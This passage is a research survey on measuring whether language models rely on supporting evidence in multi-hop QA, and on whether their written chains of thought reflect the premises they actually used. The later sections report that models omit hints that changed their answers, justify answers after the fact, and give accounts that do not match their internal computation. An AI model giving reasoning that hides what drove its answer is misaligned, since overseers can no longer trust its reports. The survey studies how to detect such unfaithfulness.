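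Guessing matters most when there are few candidate answers. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA include many comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first. A model that needs both birth dates, and picks a person at random when one is missing, will still be right half the time, so its BNR on these questions will be about 50%. The audit's prompt makes guessing more likely because the model is instructed to give only the answer and isn't offered the option of saying that the text is insufficient. Most of the reported BNR scores also come from one run per deletion, so a lucky guess isn't averaged with other runs.

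*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) describes a set-up in which a model may decline to answer. Each question comes with several contexts, ordered from insufficient to more than sufficient. A good model declines until the context supports the answer, then answers, and keeps its answer when redundant evidence is added. A model that always answers may be right at every level, but when the context is insufficient it is relying on memorized information or guessing.

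### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues also rewrote the MuSiQue questions so that each step would matter. In their illustration, a question asks for the museum that displays a manuscript by a certain man's son. They made three changes:

- **Invented names.** The researchers replace each name with a made-up one. The father, Alan Reed, is now Evan Hale. The manuscript changes from *River Notes* to *Winter Letters*, and North Museum turns into Harbor Museum. No model can remember where *Winter Letters* is on display. The original passages stay in the context as background.
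- **Split relations.** For at least half of the steps, including the last, two statements replace one. An exhibition catalogue lists *Winter Letters* under entry E7, and entry E7 names Harbor Museum as the venue. Neither statement is enough alone.
- **Complete competing paths.** Evan's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is at Harbor Museum. The text now adds that his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is at West Museum. A model that looks for any manuscript in a museum finds two, and only the word "son" in the question decides between them.

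Unlike an ordinary distractor, a competing path leads all the way to a wrong answer. Jiang and Bansal used fake paragraphs for a similar purpose, but they copied only the paragraph with the answer.

Average BNR rose from 27.4% on the original questions to 94.4% on the 790 rebuilt ones. With the full context, the models answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly, compared with 86% to 89% of the originals. Because the rebuilt questions are harder, each model answered a different set correctly, so the researchers also compared BNR on only the questions that each model answered correctly in both versions. It rose by 67 to 70 points on these. Two annotators checked 100 rebuilt questions, a third settled their disagreements, and 98 were judged sound.

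Further tests on 73 questions show what the changes contributed. The figures are averages for the same three models.

| Version | Accuracy, full context | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and split relations | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with flexible competing paths | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, with strict competing paths | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| The same, with both kinds of path | 82.8 | 91.3 |

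A strict path breaks the required relation only at the step under test; for example, the son translated another manuscript instead of writing it. A flexible path may also break at a later step; for example, a museum stores the manuscript but doesn't display it. Each kind raised BNR by nearly 30 points on its own, and using both added only about 5 more. The table doesn't show the separate effects of the invented names and the split relations, because the researchers introduced them together.

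Invented names raise BNR even if a model never connects facts. The answer is a made-up name that appears only in the paragraph for the last step, so deleting that paragraph always breaks the answer. A model that reads only that paragraph would score 1/2 on a two-step question, 1/3 on a three-step question and 1/4 on a four-step question. Across 39 two-step, 23 three-step and 11 four-step questions, its BNR would be 41%.

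The 57.9% should be read against this baseline. If deleting the last step always broke the answer, deleting an earlier step did so only about 29% of the time. The models could not have remembered the invented facts, so they must have reached most of their surviving answers through surface cues, by finding the only manuscript with a museum. When both kinds of competing path were present, deleting an earlier step broke the answer roughly 85% of the time.

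The same method worked on other material. On 81 questions from FRAMES, a set whose questions link several Wikipedia articles, BNR rose from 6.6–8.1% to about 89%. In a version with much longer texts, built around 216 invented fact chains, BNR was 96.5–98.1%. The three models answered only 27–41% of these long-text questions correctly, so each of their BNR figures is based on 58 to 89 questions.

### Does a competing path create the failure it measures?

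One objection is that a competing path may itself cause the model to fail after a deletion. Suppose the evaluator deletes the statement that Evan's son wrote *Winter Letters*. The text still places *Winter Letters* at Harbor Museum, but the only manuscript it now connects with Evan's family is the nephew's, at West Museum. The prompt requires an answer, so the model gives West Museum, and BNR counts the deleted fact as necessary. Without the competing path, the same model would have answered "Harbor Museum" and BNR would have counted the fact as unnecessary, even though the model could not establish what the son wrote in either case.

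Evidence suggests that the competing paths mislead models. Even with the full context, 64% to 70% of the three models' wrong answers on the rebuilt questions exactly matched the answer at the end of a planned competing path. Older models were much easier to mislead. On the 73 questions, the average accuracy of six earlier models, including GPT-4o, fell from 58.8% to 19.5% when the researchers added both kinds of path. The researchers did not publish how many wrong answers matched a competing path after a deletion, a count that would show how many failures the competing paths caused.

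The best defence of the method is the models' accuracy with the full context. A model that ignored the difference between a son and a nephew would have no good way to choose between the two museums, yet the models chose correctly on 69% to 84% of the questions, so they must have used the distinguishing fact on many of them. The competing paths also leave the logic unchanged, because once that statement is removed, the text doesn't establish which manuscript the son wrote, with or without those paths. They change how often a model that has lost the fact can still guess the right answer.

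The objection is right about what the number means, but it doesn't make the rebuilt questions a bad test. These models have a BNR of 91% when a plausible wrong answer is available, and 58% in the version without competing paths, where there is none. The higher figure doesn't measure the share of facts that the models use in ordinary text.

The scores on the rebuilt version are harder to interpret than they look, for two reasons. Deleting a fact removes the whole paragraph that contains it, which sometimes includes part of a competing path, so the wrong answer may also lose its support. Deleting background text also broke 7% to 10% of right answers on the rebuilt questions, compared with 2% to 3% on the originals. This is far below the 94% for labelled facts, but it shows that the rebuilt questions are more fragile in general.

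The audit also covered two earlier attempts to mislead models with false chains, using 300 questions from each. BNR was 43.5% for FalseCoTQA, which is built on MuSiQue, and 48.9% for a version of HotpotQA with plausible distractors. Both scores are well above those for the ordinary benchmarks but far below those for the rebuilt questions. The differences from the ordinary benchmarks are only suggestive, because neither score comes from the same questions as the score for the ordinary version.

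### Swapping evidence between questions

Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, replaces the evidence instead of deleting it. Each question keeps its wording and its correct label but receives the evidence that belongs to another question. The score is

$$\Delta\text{Evi} = \text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shuf}},$$

where $\text{Acc}_{\text{full}}$ is accuracy with the right evidence and $\text{Acc}_{\text{shuf}}$ is average accuracy over several random swaps. A score near zero means that it makes no difference which evidence the model sees.

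Shao tested a simple classifier based on word counts and up to four small language models, including BERT:

| Dataset | ΔEvi, word-count classifier | ΔEvi, language models |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.13 | 0.63 to 0.68 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | −0.01 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, reconstructed | About 0 | At most 0.002 |

A test of this kind can mislead when the model is too weak to use the evidence, as the word-count classifier was on SNLI. Its result suggested that the evidence didn't matter, but every stronger model gave the opposite result. A low BNR could also mislead, because a model with a good memory can do without evidence that another model needs.

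The HotpotQA result comes from a reconstructed version of the benchmark in which the model predicts a label instead of answering the question. A rule assigns each item's label according to its question type, answer type and number of supporting facts. The rule gave the same label to 578 of the 600 test items, and a classifier that saw only the question was right 97.5% of the time. Shao treats this as a warning case, not as proof that the evidence is irrelevant.

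Unlike deletion, swapping needs no supporting-fact labels and still gives the model a normal-looking text. But it removes all the evidence at once, so it can't show whether a model used every fact or only one. A model could answer the earlier question, about the former name of the animal that a reserve in the Congo protects, by reading only the paragraph on bonobos. The model would lose its answer after a swap and appear to depend on the evidence, but deleting one paragraph at a time would reveal that it never used the paragraph on the reserve.

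Shao's results on FEVER also show why it is useful to let a model abstain. One model abstained on at least 1,980 of 2,000 claims each time the evidence was swapped. An abstention suggests that the model detected insufficient evidence, whereas a wrong answer could mean that a passage had misled it.

### What an unchanged answer can hide

A model may react to the loss of a fact without changing its answer. To detect this, Lei and Liu compared the model's preferences before and after a deletion. Before writing the first word of an answer, a language model gives a log-probability to every token in its vocabulary. Let $\ell_O$ be this list of numbers for the original text and $\ell_X$ the list for the shortened one, and let a tilde mean that the average has been subtracted. Their score is

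$$\text{SELD}(X) = 1 - \frac{\langle \tilde{\ell}_X, \tilde{\ell}_O \rangle}{\lVert \tilde{\ell}_X \rVert \, \lVert \tilde{\ell}_O \rVert},$$

which is one minus the correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the model ranks and spaces its options in the same way, even if its overall confidence has changed.

For each question, Lei and Liu deleted a labelled sentence and, separately, an unlabelled sentence of exactly the same length from the same paragraph. When neither deletion changed the answer, the score was higher for the labelled sentence in 82.7% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The result was the same when they excluded the model's 1,000 most likely tokens. The effect of losing the fact is therefore spread across words that the model would almost never have produced.

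This suggests that models respond to labelled facts even when their answers survive without them, but it doesn't show that they reason with those facts. Labelled sentences tend to be more relevant to the question than their neighbours. A separate program, given only the question and the deleted sentence, rated how well the two matched and picked out the labelled sentence 75.7% of the time. The model's response may therefore reflect the sentence's relevance more than its place in a chain of reasoning.

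Tao and colleagues state that BNR measures whether a right answer survives a deletion and can't establish whether the model used the fact internally. A model that follows the labelled chain when it is complete, but answers from memory when a link is missing, would have a low BNR even though it had used every fact. Another model might have a high BNR because the text left after each deletion pointed it towards a competing answer, and that score would not show how the model combined the facts when it had them all.

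## Do written reasoning steps show which premises were used?

Deleting a fact shows whether a model can answer without it, but the model may still have used the fact when it was there. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought, and this might be a better guide to which facts they used. On the Namibia question, a model might write, "Sam Nujoma was the first President and Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him, so the answer is Pohamba." That sentence includes facts from both labelled paragraphs, much like a supporting-fact label made by the model itself.

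A reader who trusts such a label assumes that the cited premises influenced the step, the step influenced the answer, and the reasoning leaves out nothing important. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set similar conditions for a faithful chain of thought in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers involving chains of thought, and estimate that 22% include a method or safety argument that depends on the reasoning being faithful.

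### Linking each step to its premises

One approach is to have another model add the citations. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, start from a finished solution to a maths problem and link each step to the earlier steps it rests on. The premises of a step are a minimal set for that step, instead of for the final answer. Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of asking a model for the links:

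- **Aggregative.** The model sees the question, the steps so far and the next step, and lists all the premises of that step at once.
- **Dyadic.** The model considers one earlier step at a time and decides whether it is a premise of the later one.

For a ten-step solution, the aggregative method takes 9 queries and the dyadic method takes 45. The extra queries didn't help much. On correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4o's recall rose from 93.7 to 99.0 with the dyadic method, but its precision fell from 89.4 to 75.3. With the dyadic method, GPT-4o tended to mark the premises of premises. If step 5 used a total from step 4, and step 4 used a price from step 2, it often linked step 5 to step 2 as well.

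The links help a checker find mistakes because it can judge each step against its premises alone, without the distraction of the rest of the solution. With the links, GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying GSM8K steps as correct or faulty rose from 68.5% to 79.8%. Mukherjee and colleagues report overall gains of 6 to 16 points, though their full results range from a 5-point loss for the smallest Llama model on competition problems to a 17-point gain for a large Qwen model on GSM8K. The improvement was greatest for steps that are valid on their own but build on an earlier mistake. In wrong GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o identified 13% of these steps with the full solution in view and 45% with the links. However, checkers also fault good steps more often when they use the links. On correct solutions to the competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%.

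The reference links came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which read the same solutions. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found a discrepancy in the premises of four. Like a HotpotQA worker's labels, the links record a reader's judgment, in this case what a careful reader thinks a step rests on. Nobody changed a premise to see whether the model that wrote the solution would have written a different step. The links do improve error-finding, which is a good reason to have them whichever premises that model relied on.

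Longer reasoning is harder to check this way. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) applied the aggregative method to 13 traces containing about 2,000 sentences. They translated each step and its premises into formulas for Z3, a program that tests logical consistency, and checked factual claims by web search. The system's recall for errors was 0.80, but its precision was only 0.31. GPT-5, prompted to answer yes or no for each sentence, had lower recall (0.66) and higher precision (0.43). One cause of the system's low precision is that Z3 rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption, and such assumptions are common in ordinary reasoning.

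### Changing a premise and rerunning the model

Changing a premise and checking whether a step changes too can test whether the premise shaped that step. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) does this with GPT-4o on 50 ProntoQA problems, where the stored proof lists the premises of every step. The test replaces the last term in one premise with an invented word, reruns the model and compares each step's conclusion before and after. As a control, it also rewords the premise without changing its meaning ("all" becomes "every") to identify steps that change because of wording alone.

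In one problem GPT-4o wrote: "Since bonkuses are bunkuses and Stella is a bonkus, Stella is a bunkus." This step has two premises, a rule about bonkuses and a statement that introduces Stella. Here is what correct reasoning would give after each substitution:

| Change to the text | What follows about Stella | Does the step's conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | She is a bunkus | – |
| "Bunkus" becomes "zqbunkus" everywhere | She is a zqbunkus | Yes |
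| "Bonkus" becomes "zqbonkus" everywhere | She is a bunkus | No |
| "Bonkus" becomes "zqbonkus" only in the statement about Stella | Nothing, because no rule mentions zqbonkuses | Yes |

The main version of the test makes each replacement everywhere the word appears. It detects that the step depends on the rule, as the second row shows. But it can't detect that the step depends on the statement about Stella, because the new word appears in both premises and cancels out.

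Nakamura's results follow this pattern closely. The test found all 150 dependencies on premises that determine a step's conclusion. The 33 dependencies it missed were all on premises that introduce an individual. It also reported 39 false dependencies, 36 of them because GPT-4o's output varied between runs. Its F1 against the proofs was 0.806.

A check based on repeated answers scored 0.343. The model answers the same question five times, and any step that keeps recurring is counted as dependent on every premise. The check never changes a premise, so it can't distinguish between premises, and outscoring it means little. A simple text comparison of the steps before and after the substitution scored 0.787 for GPT-4o. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 0.874, slightly above the full method's 0.872. Most of the full method's performance seems to come from the substitution itself.

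In 30 cases, a step cited a premise, but its conclusion stayed the same when the test changed that premise. Nakamura calls these misrepresentations and counts the step about Stella among them. But that step's conclusion would also have stayed the same if the model had used the statement about Stella as the step indicated. The test did detect the dependency when it replaced the word in that statement alone.

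The same flaw undermines the paper's most striking figure. GPT-4o solved all 50 problems, and 33 of its solutions (66%) contained at least one step that was insensitive to a premise in its proof, which Nakamura calls "right answer, wrong reasoning". In all 33, the steps were insensitive only to premises that introduce an individual. A perfect reasoner would show this insensitivity in every problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose output was more regular, showed it in 49 of 50. An earlier version of the study reported 28% for GPT-4o, including two cases that involved other premises, but both disappeared after Nakamura corrected errors in the substitutions and in how steps were matched to proofs. The 66% is therefore very weak evidence of wrong reasoning, and Nakamura acknowledges this limitation.

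Adding the single-premise substitution raises recall from 0.82 to 0.90, but it breaks the chain, so every later step may change. A filter that discounts these later changes brings the F1 to 0.819. The broken problems also led GPT-4o to write output the program couldn't interpret about 30% of the time.

GPT-4o's steps did respond to their premises, at least when those premises were rules. However, ProntoQA is a favourable setting because it uses invented words that no model can have memorised and sentences simple enough for a program to parse.

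### Estimating what each step depends on

*AttriCoT* doesn't need a benchmark with known proofs. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced it to estimate how strongly each step in a piece of reasoning depends on everything before it:

1. Split the question and the model's output into units, such as sentences.
2. Delete one unit and feed the rest back to the model.
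3. Record how probable the model finds each later unit, word for word as it originally wrote it.
4. Repeat for every unit, then fit a linear model to the results.

If $x_s$ and $y_\tau$ are 1 when a unit of the question or an earlier step is present and 0 when it is absent, the fitted model for step $t$ is

$$\log P(\text{step } t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, x_s + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, y_\tau.$$

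A large $\alpha_{s,t}$ means that the step depends strongly on sentence $s$ of the question, and a large $\beta_{\tau,t}$ means the same for earlier step $\tau$. The constant $\gamma_t$ is the estimate when nothing comes before the step. The model doesn't have to generate any new text, so fifty units take about fifty quick runs.

The researchers judged each set of scores by deleting the units it ranked highest for a given step and measuring how far the step's probability fell. The table gives their results on GSM8K, where a higher number means the ranking found units that mattered more. Thought Anchors is an earlier method that also hides one sentence at a time. In the last two columns, a language model ranked the earlier units by importance, using whichever of two prompts worked better.

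| Model that wrote the reasoning | AttriCoT | Thought Anchors | Its own ranking | Ranking by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 107.3 | 135.8 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 117.8 | 142.6 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 67.5 | 72.1 |

The models' rankings of their own earlier steps scored at most about half as well as AttriCoT's. This matters for using citations as labels because the models were reporting what their own steps rested on. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that had written none of the reasoning, ranked the steps slightly better in every case, so having written the reasoning gave the models no apparent advantage. However, the test favours AttriCoT because both are based on deletion. The models also gave their rankings afterwards, in reply to a separate prompt, so a citation made while reasoning could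 be more accurate.

AttriCoT also shows when a model draws on the question. The model's dependence on the question is high at the start, falls as it builds on its own steps, and generally rises again somewhere between the middle of the output and about four fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the model is by then checking its answer against the question. If so, a premise cited late in the reasoning may have confirmed an answer the model had already reached.

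AttriCoT, like other tests that delete one fact at a time, underrates repeated facts. If two earlier steps state the same fact, both get low scores, even though the later step needs one of them.

### Whether the answer depends on the steps

A step can depend on its premises and still contribute nothing to the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model. In one problem, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let it continue, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

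Lanham and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at various points and asked for an answer. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, while on algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time. On most tasks, larger models depended less on what they had written. Lanham and colleagues suggested that a model relies on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it.

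Jia and Mu (2026) found strong support for this idea in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that Google's Gemma-2-9B had solved, put a mistake into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue.

| Benchmark | Gemma's usual accuracy | Continuations that followed the mistake to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
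| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mistakes in GSM8K were numerical and those in the other tasks were verbal, so the researchers also tested numerical mistakes on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. The model followed 64.5% of them, so difficulty matters much more than the kind of mistake. A model trained specifically to reason followed fewer mistakes.

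When a model recovers from a planted mistake, it may have ignored its written reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the recoveries into these two groups, but the share it classed as ignoring the reasoning ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the wording of its instructions. The share of cases in which the tested model followed the mistake didn't depend on that wording, so it is the more reliable figure.

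People can't easily tell from the text which steps matter, and neither can other models. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by restarting the model from just before it and just after it, 50 times each, and comparing how often it reached its original answer. If $V(s)$ is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ is the chance once the model has added step $a$, the importance of the step is

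$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).$$

In one geometry solution, the model twice remarked in similar words that it might have made an error. One remark had no effect, while the other raised the chance of a correct final answer from about 52% to 94%. For a small Qwen model, fewer than 2% of steps clearly changed that chance by 10 percentage points or more. Language models that read the reasoning did poorly at guessing which steps had this effect. Training them for the task helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but when it was right they still scored only 10% to 20% of the maximum possible given the measurement noise.

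A logically necessary step can have no importance by this measure. Suppose a model is working out whether a logical expression is true and would get the right answer from any starting point. The argument needs the step that evaluates one part of the expression, but writing that step doesn't make the right answer any more likely. A citation in such a step may correctly identify a necessary fact without showing that writing the step helped the model.

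### Influences the reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning can contain only genuine premises and still omit whatever decided the answer. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint to the prompt. In an early experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the options in the prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the right one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it pointed to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning justified the chosen option and never mentioned the pattern.

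Models trained to reason at length are better at reporting what they used, but their rates vary widely. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to prompts and counted how often a model mentioned the hint that changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Across the kinds of hint, the lowest rate was 35.5%.

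These rates depend on the classification method, as three methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the answer that followed in only 28.6%. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it. However, short answers leave out most of what the reasoning contains, and a keyword can appear when a model is only comparing its own answer with the hint.

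Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint may just be incomplete, since any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. In their experiments with small models on multi-step questions, at least 80% of the explanations omitted the hint that had changed the answer. They then sampled many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of a given number would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% for one model with 16 explanations but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting.

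A model that mentions a hint in 13% of its explanations has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, since $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. One mention shows that the model can report the hint, but someone who reads a single explanation would usually not see it mentioned.

Their other finding is more persuasive. Part of a hint's effect on the answer passed through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. That reasoning therefore helped produce the answer, but it would still be misleading if read as a list of premises. The list of facts from the invented model that relied on a distractor in the Namibia question was misleading in the same way, although it matched the labels perfectly.

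### Evidence from inside the model

Barez and colleagues describe two cases in which researchers at Anthropic compared a model's account with its internal computation. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In the other case, a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The written solution gave a cosine as 0.8, which led to 4, but the internal analysis showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8. Someone checking only the text would therefore have recorded 0.8 as a premise of the answer.

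Several methods are meant to make such comparisons routine. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates a model's internal state into words at each point in its reasoning, then trains a classifier to detect where the written reasoning does not match that state. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) estimates a step's influence by altering the model's parameters and measuring the change in its confidence. It is easier to read a model's internal state than to show how that state affects its behaviour. Jia and Mu could predict from Gemma's internal activity whether it would follow a planted mistake, but pushing that activity in the opposite direction mostly left its behaviour unchanged.

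*Position* (2026) describes a useful first test that needs no access to the model's internals. An evaluator rewrites a question to change the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning, then checks whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. To apply this to supporting facts, an evaluator would change each cited premise and expect a different answer, then change the uncited ones and expect the same answer.

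Editing a premise and rerunning the model would still leave doubt when the text supports an answer in two ways. In the story about Fae, for example, the rules about cats and hunters each imply that Fae is a carnivore. If a model cites the rule about cats and an evaluator edits that rule, the model can use the rule about hunters in the rerun. To find out which rule it used the first time, a researcher would have to intervene during that run. They could replace the model's internal representation of "each cat is a carnivore" with its representation of "each cat is an insectivore", leave everything else alone, and see whether the next step changes. Doing the same to the rule about hunters should have no effect if the citation is accurate.

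Barez and colleagues caution that such interventions can disturb more than their target, and that the most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models. There may also be no single route to find, because models often process several in parallel, and when one fails another can take over. A model that used both the cat and the hunter but cited only the cat would have left out one of its premises.
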